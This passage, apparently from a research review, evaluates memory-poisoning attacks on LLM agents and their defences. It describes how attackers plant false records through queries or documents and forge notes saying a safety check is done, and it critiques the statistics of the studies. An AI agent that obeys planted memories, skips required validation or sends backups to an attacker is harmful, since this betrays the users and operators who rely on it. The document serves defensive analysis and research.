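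*MemPoison*, a benchmark that shares its name with the attack paper mentioned earlier, also found that agents were exposed to more malicious records when they retrieved more records overall. When an attack was split over several records, harmful behaviour rose most steeply once agents retrieved about two records, since the parts have to appear together. Operators may still have good reason to retrieve more than the minimum. The benchmark's agents did very badly at their ordinary tasks when they retrieved nothing. And in a memory with thousands of harmless records and only a few malicious ones, retrieving more might weaken the attack, because most of the extra records might be harmless.

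### How far the comparison with the original holds

Sunil and colleagues present their result as evidence that MINJA's success depended on favourable test conditions. Their baseline partly supports this, since the first two rows of the table differ only in what the memory held at the start. Their figures are much harder to compare with the original ones, because they tested a weaker attack as well as a fuller memory. They sent two or four attack requests, whereas Dong and colleagues sent 15, each over several rounds, and ended with malicious records that looked like ordinary questions.

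The repeat also searched memory by edit distance, whereas Dong and colleagues had used embeddings. Edit distance is the agent's default, according to *EHRAgent* (2024), the paper that introduced it, so in this respect the repeat is closer to the original design. But many current memory systems use embeddings, which would not penalise extra text character by character, and six records might protect those systems much less.

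The team attribute the drop to correct records about the victim, but the repeat also lacked a control in which the memory held only unrelated records. With retrieval by edit distance, the four general health queries alone might have caused the drop. The two records about the victim were also imperfect competitors. One contains a placeholder instead of a laboratory test code, so it would not have run as written. The study names MIMIC-III as its data source, yet its patient numbers have the format used in eICU, the other hospital database.

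Results varied widely between patients in the original tests, and a single victim-target pair can't capture that variation. Testing fifty wordings of the attack against one patient shows only how much the wording matters.

Some of the percentages are also inconsistent with 50 attempts, which would make every rate a multiple of 2 per cent. The 62 per cent fits, but 6.67 and 26.67 per cent match 1 and 4 successes out of 15, or the same fractions of a larger total. Some of the Llama figures need yet other totals, and one injection rate, 99.95 per cent, would require more than 1,800 attempts. Perhaps the team left out failed runs, or some figures are typing errors. The main result for GPT-4o-mini holds even on the least favourable reading, because the exact 95 per cent interval for 1 success in 15 ends at 32 per cent, while the interval for 31 in 50 starts at 47 per cent. Llama's 0 per cent is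 weaker evidence than it appears if it comes from 15 attempts, because the true rate could then be as high as 22 per cent.

The study appears to use "injection success rate" in two senses. For GPT-4o-mini, it attributes a low rate to the search not selecting the malicious records, so the figure measures retrieval. For Llama, it describes the rate as the share of malicious requests that the model accepted, which is closer to measuring storage. Llama's 99 per cent and GPT-4o-mini's 26 per cent therefore do not show that Llama is easier to poison.

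### Larger memories and newer models

A memory of six records is tiny. In one part of their benchmark, Yang and colleagues load an average of 48 harmless conversations, about 500 messages, into memory before the agent starts work. Sunil and colleagues argue that a hospital system with millions of records would be even harder to attack. That is plausible if many of those records resemble the victim's question, but a million records about other subjects may not compete with the malicious ones for retrieval.

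*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a version of MINJA adapted to arrive through outside content. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 and retrieved five records at a time, using embeddings, from a memory that held 1,000 harmless records, including the correct answers to the test questions. The attack still succeeded in 48.2 per cent of cases, averaged over 12 combinations of agent framework and memory system. Without poisoning, the agents did what the attacker wanted in 0.35 per cent of cases. The paper compares MINJA with its own attack, so exaggerating MINJA's success would have made the new attack look weaker by comparison.

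The paper compares the 48.2 per cent with a retrieval rate of 87.6 per cent and concludes that agents often fail to use a malicious record they have retrieved. But it counts a retrieval even when rewriting has removed the attacker's aim from the record. In most configurations, the aim survived in only 53 to 63 per cent of cases, so much of the gap seems to arise when the memory system writes the record. When the aim survived, the agents probably acted on it about four times in five, even though the correct answer was also in memory.

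The same tests included the attack from *When Agents Remember Too Much*. In that paper, the attack stored its records about 98 per cent of the time and took effect in about 60 per cent of cases. In these tests, it succeeded in 27 to 39 per cent of cases in most configurations. The 1,000 harmless records cannot explain the whole drop, because the storage rate also fell, to between 34 and 54 per cent, and storage happens before records compete for retrieval. The two papers also used different agents and tasks.

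The attack's success depends heavily on how closely the later task resembles the false record. Pulipaka and colleagues found that when the task was related to a retrieved false memory, models acted on that memory in between 60 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 89 per cent (Gemini 3.1) of cases. For unrelated tasks, end-to-end success was at most 5 per cent. MINJA's victims ask the kind of question that the false records address, so the rates for related tasks are more relevant to them.

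A tool protects an agent from a false memory only if the agent uses it to check the disputed claim itself. An assistant that can look up the rent in a bank ledger has good reason to ignore a false memory of the amount. The health-records agent also has a lookup tool, but it queries the database for the wrong patient, and the genuine data it gets back do not expose the error.

### A trust score for every record

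Sunil and colleagues also tried to keep false records out of the memory, or at least out of the context. Their defence works in five steps:

1. Before the agent runs, a filter searches the request for suspicious phrases and control characters. If these checks are inconclusive, a language model classifies the request. The system skips anything it considers high-risk.
2. The agent answers the request, and a second filter examines the code it wrote. The filter looks for dangerous operations, and may ask a language model whether the code is relevant to the question. Each failed check lowers the trust score, which runs from 0 to 1.
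3. The system adjusts the score by comparing the answer with the correct one in the dataset, looking for known patterns of poisoning and, optionally, running the code again in isolation.
4. It stores the record only if the final score is high enough and no critical check has failed.
5. When a later request arrives, the system lowers each record's score according to its age and excludes those that fall below a threshold. It ranks the rest by trust and similarity to the request.

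The team tested the defence with 101 attack requests on two models, each of which served as both agent and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate records reached the memory stage, and the system rejected them all, including the harmless ones. No score was above 0.4. The leakage rate was therefore 0 per cent, but only 2 of the 101 attack requests had reached this stage. The paper suggests that earlier checks probably caught many of the others. Switching the memory off would give an operator the same protection without having to run the checks.

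With Gemini-2.0-Flash, the system accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave each of the 82 a score of 1.0. The team found that 54 of them were malicious. The 69 rejected records scored between 0.28 and 0.40, but the study doesn't report how many were malicious, so the defence's detection rate is unknown. If each of the 101 attack requests produced one candidate and the other 50 candidates were harmless, the system accepted 53 per cent of the malicious records and 56 per cent of the harmless ones, which is about as good as choosing at random.

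Moving the trust threshold would not have helped in the Gemini run, although the abstract calls for calibrating it carefully. No record scored between 0.4 and 1.0, so every threshold in that range, even the strictest, admits the same records, including all 54 malicious ones. The score itself needs calibrating. If it were well calibrated, about 90 per cent of the records with a score of 0.9 would be safe, but in this run only 34 per cent of the records with a perfect score were safe.

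### Why trusted records can be false

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the defence worked as a "confidence filter" and let attacks through because the model was confident in them. They did not measure the model's confidence separately, but their explanation makes sense. A malicious record in this attack can contain tidy, harmless code that answers a sensible medical question, so it will pass both code checks and a model's check of whether the code is relevant. The only fault in the record is its claim about which patient is which, and a model can be completely confident in a false claim if it has no independent information about it. Using the same model as agent and guard makes this worse, because a record that misleads the agent may well mislead the guard too.

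Some of the failure may have a simpler cause. The study identified the 54 malicious records by a marker phrase that is on the defence's own list of suspicious phrases. A text search should have caught them, so that check may have been switched off or not working. The comparison with correct answers should also have lowered the score of any record containing the wrong patient's data. The agent may have ignored the attacker's text and answered correctly, in which case the stored records may be less dangerous than their wording suggests. The study counted what entered the memory but did not report whether later answers were wrong. The results are therefore good evidence against relying on this particular trust score, but only weak evidence against trust scores in general.

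A more basic problem is that the comparison with correct answers requires an answer key. Researchers have one because they test agents on prepared questions, but a hospital doesn't have one for a question that a clinician is asking for the first time. Even if the check had worked perfectly in the laboratory, it couldn't contribute to the score in deployment. An evaluation that includes it can therefore make the defence look better than it would be in practice.

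A trust score can also draw on the past behaviour of whoever wrote the record. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) gives each agent that writes to a shared memory a starting score of 0.667 and adjusts it as evidence accumulates. In the project's own simulation, well-behaved agents reached 0.945 with no false alarms, while an agent that behaved well for 100 operations and then began to insert contradictory content fell from 0.902 to 0.249. This approach avoids relying on a model to judge whether a record is convincing. But the score falls only after bad records start to arrive, so an attacker who needs only a few false records can build a good reputation first and insert them before it drops. Lowering the score also requires some signal that the new content is bad, which a plausible lie may not provide.

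Lowering trust in records as they age is problematic because age is poor evidence of falsehood. A patient's allergy is as true after three years as when it was recorded. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can add false records immediately before the victim uses the agent, so that they have lost hardly any trust. Suppose trust halves every 30 days and the system excludes records that score below 0.5. A correct record that started with a perfect score would be excluded after 30 days, while a false one stored an hour ago would keep almost its full score. Decay could therefore remove the older, correct records that compete with the attacker's.

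*CAPTURE* (2026) studies how agents can tell a real change in a user's preferences from a planted one, and reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that no fixed rule based on a record's age or source settles which memories to trust. Its own method, which uses the interaction history to estimate whether a record is authentic, did better at both resisting false records and learning real changes. Under adaptive attack, however, it did not reliably outperform a simple provenance filter.

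For health records, Sunil and colleagues suggest checking any claim that redirects one patient to another against a database that the agent cannot alter. This would test the claim the attack depends on, and a hospital should already have a register of its patients. The check would not help with claims that no register covers, such as a user's preferred format for invoices.

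## Forged records of the agent's own reasoning

Many agents save notes on what they decided, why, and which checks they did. An agent can reuse these notes on similar tasks instead of repeating the work. If a note falsely records a check as done, the agent may skip that check. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on this kind of memory, FARMA, and a defence, SENTINEL. Consulting the patient register, as Sunil and colleagues recommend, would not help here, because the false claim is about the agent's past work and not about a patient.

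### Why a sensible-looking record is hard to catch

Suppose a hospital's agent has to check each batch of patient data before importing it, and its memory contains a note saying that another system has already checked the batches from one laboratory. The note contains no orders or dangerous code, so a content filter finds nothing harmful in it. It does harm only if the other system never did the check. A filter that reads only the note can't determine whether it is true, so it has to either accept the note in both cases or reject it in both.

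Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, offers a more general proof that, for any fixed filter that judges records by their content at retrieval, an attacker with unlimited resources can find a false record that the filter admits. The proof overlooks a filter that rejects everything, but such a filter would make the memory useless, so the practical conclusion still holds. Sharma also built three simple filters, which looked for suspicious keywords, irregular text and unusual meaning, and false records in ordinary business prose got past all of them every time.

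Detection works somewhat better when a language model checks the meaning of the records. *MemMorph* (2026) tested false records that resembled normal experience. An LLM auditor lowered the attack success rate by 23.7 points, more than a fluency filter or a trained classifier did, but the attack still succeeded on over half the tasks. GPT-4o missed most of MINJA's malicious items on shopping and general-knowledge questions.

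If a forged note copies the format and vocabulary of genuine ones, its embedding will lie among theirs and a similarity check will not flag it. Forged notes may still be detectable as a group, for instance if a single account wrote them all within a minute. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that such metadata can reveal coordinated attacks, but that existing defences check only content.

A consensus check relies on agreement between records, which is good evidence of truth only if the records have independent origins, so ten notes from one attacker are no stronger evidence than one. The check also uses only the records that the agent retrieves for a task, so a few dozen false notes can outweigh thousands of true ones in the store if the false notes are the closest matches.

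When an agent retrieves more records, the more common kind, true or false, becomes more likely to form the majority. Suppose each retrieved record has a 25 per cent chance of being false, independently of the others. False records will then be in the majority 16 per cent of the time if the agent retrieves three records, and 5 per cent of the time if it retrieves nine. If each record has a 60 per cent chance of being false, retrieving nine records instead of three raises the chance of a false majority from 65 to 73 per cent.

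Sharma describes how false records can determine an agent's answer without being in the majority. If a defence generates several answers and picks the most common wording, it will choose a false answer that appears twice over three correct answers that are each worded differently. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that includes an adapted consensus check, skips the check when there is only one record to judge.

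The false note in the hospital could be exposed by looking outside its text for evidence that somebody did the work. If another system checked the batch, that system should have its own entry for the check, with a time and a result. Such evidence is useful only if neither the agent nor the attacker can write it. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) applies this principle to finished tasks. The software logs the agent's claim that it has finished, but never uses that claim to decide whether to stop. A separate checker, which the agent cannot edit, makes the decision.

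### An attack measured against clean memory

In FARMA, the attacker stores notes that record a required safety step as already complete, then adds notes that cite the earlier ones as precedent. The attacker can write to the memory, for example through a compromised plugin or as an insider, and can label each note as the agent's own verified work. This is much more access than MINJA requires. Karamchandani and colleagues cite MINJA as evidence that an attacker could get records stored without such access, but did not test FARMA that way.

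The attacks targeted three simulated agents. The health-records agent had to validate patient data before importing them, the question-answering agent had to look things up before answering, and the shopping agent had to compare products before buying. The attacker wanted each agent to skip that step.

An agent may skip a step without any attack, so the team ran each trial twice, once with an empty memory and once with the forged notes. They counted a success only if the agent acted safely in the first run and did what the attacker wanted in the second:

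attack success rate = trials that were safe with clean memory and unsafe with poisoned memory ÷ all trials

If an agent skips the check in 20 of 100 trials with a clean memory, and in those same 20 plus 50 more with a poisoned one, counting failures in the poisoned runs alone gives an attack success rate of 70 per cent. This measure improves on that count by excluding the 20 failures that would have happened anyway, which gives a rate of 50 per cent.

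Comparing a clean run with an attacked one doesn't remove chance entirely. An agent that acts safely in 80 per cent of runs, whatever its memory contains, will act safely in the first run and unsafely in the second in 16 per cent of trials (0.8 × 0.2). Using the same random seeds for both runs, as the team did, may reduce this, but the model still receives different text in each. A second clean run of each trial would have shown how often the agent changed its behaviour without any attack. That matters a good deal when the reported success rate is 6 per cent, though hardly at all when it is 100 per cent.

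Comparing against an empty memory is a bigger weakness, because the two runs differ both in whether the agent has notes and in whether those notes are false. In 100 harmless tasks, the health-records agent retrieved past reasoning 98 per cent of the time and used it 63.3 per cent of the time, so it relies on such notes. It might also skip validation after reading a genuine note that the data had passed, which the paper calls reasonable when the record is authentic. A third run with genuine notes would have separated the effect of false notes from that of trusting notes in general.

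### What the attack achieved

The table gives success rates with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The last three columns cover two defences, A-MemGuard (from another team) and SENTINEL.

| Agent | No defence | A-MemGuard, heuristic mode | A-MemGuard, LLM judge | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 100% (92.9–100) | 100% (92.9–100) | 100% (92.9–100) | 0% (0–7.1) |
| Question answering | 52% (38.5–65.2) | 46% (33.0–59.6) | Not reported | 6% (2.1–16.2) |
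| Shopping | 48% (34.8–61.5) | 38% (25.9–51.8) | Not reported | 0% (0–11.4) |

The health-records results were the same on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all of which are now old models. The other two agents ran only on GPT-4o-mini. A keyword filter did not change any of the success rates, as expected, because the notes were written to avoid suspicious words.

Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the gap between the agents to what each had in its context when it made its decision. The health-records agent had to make a yes-or-no decision, and nothing in its context contradicted the notes. The question-answering agent also had two retrieved passages, and the shopping agent had three product listings. This explanation is plausible and fits Pulipaka and colleagues' finding that agents can ignore a false memory when they can check the claim themselves. But the agents also differed in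 their tasks and in what counted as unsafe. Giving the health-records agent a real validation report, or hiding the product listings from the shopping agent, would have tested the explanation directly.

The team says each result comes from 50 trials, but the upper limit reported for SENTINEL on the shopping agent, 11.4 per cent, corresponds to 0 successes in 30 trials. With 50 trials it would be 7.1 per cent, as on the health-records agent. Either some trials are missing or the interval is a mistake. The discrepancy changes little, but the zero on the shopping agent may be weaker evidence than the zero on the health-records agent.

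The intervals also don't reflect how varied the trials were. The forged notes for the health-records agent referred to the exact data source used in the test. If the 50 trials were close variations on one import task, they show that the attack works reliably on that task but provide much less evidence about the agent's other work.

### How A-MemGuard works

The researchers designed FARMA partly to defeat consensus checks, and A-MemGuard is the best-known defence of that kind for agent memory. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, start from the observation that a record can look harmless alone and still lead to bad decisions in a particular task. Their defence therefore compares what the agent would do on the basis of each record:

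1. The agent retrieves several records for a request, four in most of the experiments.
2. A language model works out separately how it would answer from each record, and reduces each answer to a short chain of names and the relations between them.
3. An LLM judge compares the chains and marks those that are inconsistent with the others or look unsafe.
4. The system removes the records behind the marked chains before the agent plans its answer.
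5. It keeps the bad chains in a separate memory of "lessons", and warns the agent if a later plan resembles one of them.

Wei and colleagues explicitly assume that most of the memory is harmless. They report that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by "over 95%", and the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, also titled *A-MemGuard*, repeats this figure. The figure comes from the results against AgentPoison. DPR and REALM are two methods of retrieving records.

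| Model and retrieval method | Health records: success at retrieval | Health records: end-to-end success | Question answering: end-to-end success | Health records: accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100 → 2.1% | 100 → 36.2% | 36.0 → 23.3% | 83.0 → 71.3% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100 → 2.1% | 100 → 36.2% | 48.1 → 42.9% | 62.5 → 63.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100 → 2.1% | 100 → 12.8% | 28.2 → 18.0% | 76.6 → 75.1% |
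| Llama 8B, REALM | 100 → 0% | 100 → 6.4% | 53.8 → 34.4% | 48.9 → 39.2% |

The reductions exceed 95 per cent only for retrieval on the health-records agent. End-to-end attack success fell by 64 to 94 per cent on that agent and by 11 to 36 per cent on the question-answering agent. MINJA's success on multiple-choice questions fell from 66.7 to 25.6 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and from 63.3 to 23.3 per cent with Llama. These reductions are useful but much smaller than the abstract suggests.

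Oddly, attacks still succeeded 36 per cent of the time even though the malicious record survived in only 2 per cent of cases. This may be because the end-to-end rate includes tasks that the agent would have got wrong anyway. Comparing each case with a clean run would have settled this and might have made A-MemGuard look better.

The defence's effect on ordinary performance also varied. Accuracy on health records fell by almost 12 points in one configuration and rose slightly in another, which is hard to reconcile with the "minimal utility cost" in the abstract. The defence also roughly doubled the amount of text the model had to process, from about 3,600 to 7,800 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). *MEMSAD* (2026), which proposes a rival check when memories are written, points out that a consensus check adds such processing to every request. Another rival, *MIND* (2026),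 reports running 70.4 per cent faster than A-MemGuard.

### Did FARMA defeat the real A-MemGuard?

Karamchandani and colleagues tested two modes. They describe A-MemGuard as comparing new memory entries with a clustered history and filtering out the outliers. The original method instead compares the reasoning that follows from each retrieved record. Wei and colleagues did try clustering and a simpler measure of distance between embeddings, but rejected both. With clustering, attack success on the health-records agent ranged from 19 to 98 per cent, depending on the setting, and the settings that blocked the malicious records at retrieval lowered accuracy to around 40 per cent. With embedding distance, attack success never fell below 72 per cent.

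The heuristic mode appears to be closer to these rejected variants than to the main method. It is also the only mode with results for the question-answering and shopping agents, so the 46 and 38 per cent are weak evidence of how A-MemGuard performs when used as Wei and colleagues recommend. The heuristic mode itself may have had no effect, because the drops from 52 to 46 per cent and from 48 to 38 per cent are differences of three and five trials in 50, which chance could easily produce.

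In the LLM-judge mode, which is closer to the original, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials on each of three models. But Karamchandani and colleagues don't say whether they used the original code or whether their version kept the memory of lessons. The code may have been hard to get, since *MEMSAD* reported in May 2026 that no public implementation was available.

The result may also depend heavily on what else was in memory. The paper describes no harmless records in the poisoned runs, and the clean runs began with an empty store. If the forged notes were alone in memory, a consensus check had no true records to compare them with, and even three notes would have formed a majority. The later notes, which cite earlier ones, would then not have been needed to beat the check. Karamchandani and colleagues write that the first few notes alone work less reliably, but they give no success rates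 with and without the later ones. When Sunil and colleagues repeated the MINJA attack, six harmless records were enough to nearly stop it. A similar test of FARMA would show whether it can build a false consensus in a memory already in use.

Other teams have found problems with A-MemGuard that don't depend on flooding the memory. *MAFIA* (2026) ran its official code with GPT-5.4-mini on health records, supplying the four closest records for each of 103 requests. Across nine victim-target pairs, A-MemGuard flagged 72 to 81 per cent of the retrieved false records from the paper's own attack, but also 41 to 48 per cent of the harmless ones. A flag therefore at most roughly doubled the odds that a record was false. In *The Misattribution Gap* (2026), A-MemGuard did even worse, detecting 7 of 14 attacks and blocking 8 of 10 harmless items, though these samples are tiny.

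The false alarms are perhaps not surprising, because genuine records often lead to different reasoning. One past request may concern a patient's weight and the next a prescription. A consensus check works best when memory is full of records that nearly repeat one another, which is not the case for many useful memories.

Some evidence also favours A-MemGuard. Sharma found that it limited attacks about as well as his own defence when the attacker had stored a single false record. Wei and colleagues found that attack success on health records fell from 42 to 4 per cent when they raised the number of retrieved records from two to eight. Both results are consistent with the assumption that most records in memory are harmless. To rely on A-MemGuard, an operator needs that assumption to hold for the records the agent actually retrieves, and an attacker with write access can try to make it fail,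 as FARMA shows.

### SENTINEL and its phrase list

SENTINEL checks notes before they enter memory, and does not rely on a majority. Four of its five layers are simple: a keyword filter, a risk value based on the record's declared source, a limit on that value, and a second search for suspicious patterns. The fifth, the Reasoning Guard, examines any record that resembles a note on past reasoning. It scores five warning signs from 0 to 1:

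- The note reads like the agent's own decision log but comes from an outside or unknown source.
- It cites more past runs than the memory has matching records for.
- It contains many phrases typical of forged notes.
- It claims a perfect record over a large number of runs.
- Its opening or layout matches the forged notes.

The guard averages the five scores and rejects the note if the average is above 0.5. At least three signs must therefore be present, which helps keep false alarms rare. The whole check takes less than a millisecond per record because it doesn't call a language model.

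With SENTINEL in place, FARMA succeeded in none of the trials on the health-records and shopping agents and in 6 per cent of those on the question-answering agent. When the researchers removed the Reasoning Guard on the health-records agent, success returned to 100 per cent. Removing any one of the other four layers made no difference, and the guard alone reduced success to zero, though the other layers may be useful against cruder attacks.

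The guard checks notes against a list of phrases and openings, which the team took from the same few FARMA templates that produced the forged notes. The test therefore shows that the guard recognises the forgeries it was built for, but not how well it would detect forgeries written by somebody else. A better test would have one team write the forgeries and another write the phrase list without seeing them.

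Karamchandani and colleagues ran a preliminary test with an attacker who knew SENTINEL's patterns and paraphrased the notes. They report that the guard "did not provide significant protection". They give no success rate for this attack, but this result matters more than the zeros in the table, since rewording a note is about the least an attacker would try. The comparison with A-MemGuard is also uneven, because SENTINEL faced an attack that its designers had studied in detail, while A-MemGuard faced one designed to defeat it. The team did not test SENTINEL against MINJA or AgentPoison.

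SENTINEL raised no false alarms on 326 harmless notes, 26 of them handwritten and 300 taken from the three agents running with clean memory. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for its false-positive rate is 0 to about 1.1 per cent. If the true rate were at the top of that range, most alarms would be false in a service where attacks are rare.

The sample may also have been too easy. If "clean" means empty here, as it does in the attack tests, the agents had no earlier work to cite, so they would seldom have written the kind of note the guard looks for. The hard cases are true notes that sound like FARMA's forged ones. A hospital that does validate data in an earlier system will have many notes saying so, often in standard phrases. Until the guard is tested on such notes, the zero is weak evidence of how it would perform in a busy system with a long history.

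The team suggests adding an LLM judge that checks the meaning of each claim. This could make paraphrasing less effective, but a judge that sees only a well-written note, like any other content filter, can't tell whether the work took place. Only one of the guard's five signs, the number of past runs, compares a claim with something that can be counted. That count comes from the memory that the attacker can write to, so a separate log of completed runs would be more trustworthy. The *MemPoison* benchmark found that checks made when a record is saved also admit harmless-looking records that do damage only when the agent later retrieves them together.

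### Signatures and proof of work

FARMA passes SENTINEL's source check because the attacker can fill in the source field. A cryptographic signature would make the source much harder to forge. In Sharma's system, a server uses a secret key to calculate a code from each legitimate record's content, session and time. It attaches the code to the record, and the agent ignores records without a valid one. For attackers who wrote to the store without the key, this cut the success rate from 93–100 per cent to zero. Giving each plugin its own key would also stop a compromised plugin from passing off its notes as the agent's. Karamchandani and colleagues did not test FARMA against signed memory, which would be the obvious next experiment.

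Signatures would not stop an attacker who gets the agent to write the false record itself, as MINJA does, because the record would carry the agent's valid signature. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) discuss a related case in which the agent summarises a malicious document and signs the summary. Their system therefore also records which earlier entries each new one came from, and blocks sensitive actions that depend on untrusted outside material. In a scripted test without live models, signatures alone stopped one of three attack types and the full system stopped all three.

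Even with a complete history, a note does not prove that the check it mentions took place, because an agent can be honestly mistaken about its own work. To prove it, the note has to link to the tool call that did the checking. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes a format in which each signed memory entry links back to the user's request, the planning step and the tool call behind it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, found that none of the memory systems it reviewed fully supports checking records against evidence or resolving conflicts between records. The only systems that fully support either task are ones that monitor the memory from outside.

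## False memories planted through documents

FARMA's attacker can write to the memory store, and MINJA's has an account on the victim's service. An outsider with neither kind of access can still plant a false memory by placing text in a document that someone else's assistant will read. In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues tested this attack on six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They call it sleeper memory poisoning because the false memory does nothing until a later conversation brings it up.

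The team built 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory. The documents came from 15 kinds of source, including news articles, court decisions, patents, program code and emails. In 500 pairs (behaviour goals), the false memory concerned the user's tastes, opinions or circumstances, such as a favourite brand or an illness. In the other 200 (action goals), it was a standing request that would lead an agent to do harm, such as uploading every backup to an outside address. In each trial, the user only asked a question about the document.

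For each memory design, the attack text was the same in every document, apart from the false memory itself. The main attack text came from an automatic search on other models, so the results show how well it works on models it was not tuned to. An attacker who tuned the text to one target would probably do better. In a side experiment with 20 wordings, each tried on 30 documents, the injection rate on GPT-5.4 ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the wording.

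### Two ways of writing to memory

ChatGPT and Claude use one design, in which the model that talks to the user also decides when to call a tool that saves memories. Mem0 uses the other, in which a second model, the manager, extracts facts worth keeping from the exchange after the assistant has answered. The manager in this study received the user's question and the assistant's answer but never the document, so a false claim could reach the memory only if the assistant repeated it and the manager then saved it.

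The table gives injection rates in per cent, with the half-width of each 95 per cent bootstrap interval.

| Who writes, and goal | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude | Gemini | Kimi | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, behaviour | 99.4 ± 0.7 | 99.8 ± 0.3 | 64.2 ± 4.2 | 88.6 ± 2.7 | 95.0 ± 1.9 | 96.2 ± 1.7 |
| Manager, behaviour | 80.4 ± 3.5 | 75.0 ± 3.8 | 13.6 ± 3.0 | 54.2 ± 4.4 | 78.8 ± 3.6 | 86.4 ± 3.0 |
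| Model, action | 97.0 ± 2.5 | 91.5 ± 3.8 | 6.5 ± 3.5 | 67.0 ± 6.5 | 81.0 ± 5.5 | 88.5 ± 5.2 |
| Manager, action | 61.5 ± 6.5 | 46.5 ± 7.3 | 5.5 ± 3.3 | 59.0 ± 7.0 | 65.0 ± 6.5 | 82.5 ± 5.0 |

GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 499 of 500 behaviour cases, while Claude saved it in 13 of 200 action cases. Samples of this size leave no doubt that the models differ. (The paper's appendix puts DeepSeek's rate in the first row at 82.2 per cent instead of 96.2, perhaps a figure left over from an earlier run.)

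A separate manager lowered the injection rate for every model, but the size of the drop depended on the manager. The team replayed 70 conversations per assistant through five managers. Pooled over the six assistants, the injection rate was 24.3 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 as manager and 63.8 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most permissive of the five, so the rates in the table's manager rows might be much lower with a different manager.

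Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that the choice of manager matters more than the choice of assistant, but their figures support this only if Claude is excluded. Averaged over the five managers, the rates range from 11 per cent for Claude to 57 per cent for DeepSeek, a factor of about five, while the managers differ by a factor of 2.6. Without Claude, the assistants differ by a factor of about two.

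Harmless memories already in the store made little difference to most models here, although they nearly stopped MINJA when Sunil and colleagues repeated it. This is not surprising, because memories compete with each other when the agent retrieves them, not when it saves them.

### How much of Claude's resistance belongs to Claude

Claude's low rates seem to result from safer training, and its refusals support this. When Claude saved nothing, it openly rejected the planted request in 42 per cent of behaviour cases and 61 per cent of action cases, while the other models mostly just answered the user's question.

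But the team didn't test bare models. They imitated each company's product, including its standing instructions, its memory tool and the way it presents an uploaded document to the model. They reconstructed much of this from leaked prompts. They then ran three of the models in each other's setups, on 100 cases:

| Model | GPT-style setup | Claude-style setup | Gemini-style setup |
|---|---|---|---|
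| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 accepted almost every false memory in its own setup and almost none in the other two, so changing the setup alone can make a very vulnerable model very resistant to this attack. Claude kept part of its advantage in the GPT-style setup, where it accepted 56 per cent of the false memories on action goals, compared with 94 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 100 per cent for Gemini. Kimi and DeepSeek ran only in a generic setup adapted from the GPT one, so their high rates may be due as much to that setup as to the models.

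The swap changed every part of the setup at once, so it doesn't show which part protects the model. One candidate is the document's label. The GPT-style setup inserts the document as unlabelled plain text, while the other two put it in a labelled wrapper, which may help a model tell it from the user's own words. The attack text may also suit the GPT-style memory tool, and a different text could do better against the other setups. Testing one change at a time would be worthwhile, since a developer can change a setup much faster than retrain a model.

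### What the false memories did later

In the second half of the study, the team placed false memories directly into the store and ran 400 new sessions without the original document. Half were conversations of three to six turns, and half were agent tasks in a simulated workspace modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works with files and tools. In each group, 100 sessions were on a subject related to the false memory and 100 were not.

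Measuring the stages separately shows where an attack fails, and hence which safeguard would help. It also avoids the tiny samples that would result from testing later stages only on memories the model had accepted. Claude accepted only 15 of the 200 action memories, even when success with any one of several attack texts counted. To get realistic wording for the planted memories, the researchers asked each model directly to save them. Claude refused 43.5 per cent of the action memories, so the team substituted wordings from more compliant models. Many of the memories tested on Claude were therefore ones it would not have stored at a user's explicit request.

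The ranges below cover all six models. Retrieval was by a second language model that picked the relevant memories.

| Goal | Later task | Retrieval rate | Usage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Related | 90–95% | 42–85% |
| Behaviour | Unrelated | 3–8% | 0–6% |
| Action | Related | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| Action | Unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% |

When the task is unrelated to the false memory, the memory system seldom retrieves it and the model seldom acts on it. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that models treat a related false memory as useful context, much as they would a genuine preference, which is the kind of information memory is meant to supply.

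The drop in retrieval depends on the design. A system that used embeddings to search a store of 40 to 60 memories returned false action memories for 98 to 99 per cent of unrelated tasks, even when it retrieved only five records. The team attributes this to the similarity between such memories and agent tasks in general. The store may also have contained little else about office work, since its other entries were personal facts about the user. A store full of genuine work instructions would be a harder test for the attacker.

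The end-to-end rates on unrelated action tasks were at most 5 per cent when a second model picked the memories and at most 11 per cent when the system put every memory into the context. For retrieval by embeddings, the team estimates a rate of up to 27.5 per cent, on Gemini, but this is probably too high because it assumes that Gemini acts on 41.7 per cent of the memories it sees. That figure is based on just 12 memories that the second model had already judged relevant. When Gemini saw every memory, it acted on 10.6 per cent of them.

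The usage rates also depend on generous definitions. For action goals, the LLM judge counted it as a success if the agent carried out the goal, attempted it or took steps towards it. People checked 80 of the judge's verdicts and found two errors, both failures it had counted as successes. For behaviour goals, the judge scored influence from 1 to 4, and even a single mild hint of influence counted. If only clear influence counts, the rate over all 200 conversations falls from 21 to 16 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 45.5 to 38 per cent for DeepSeek.

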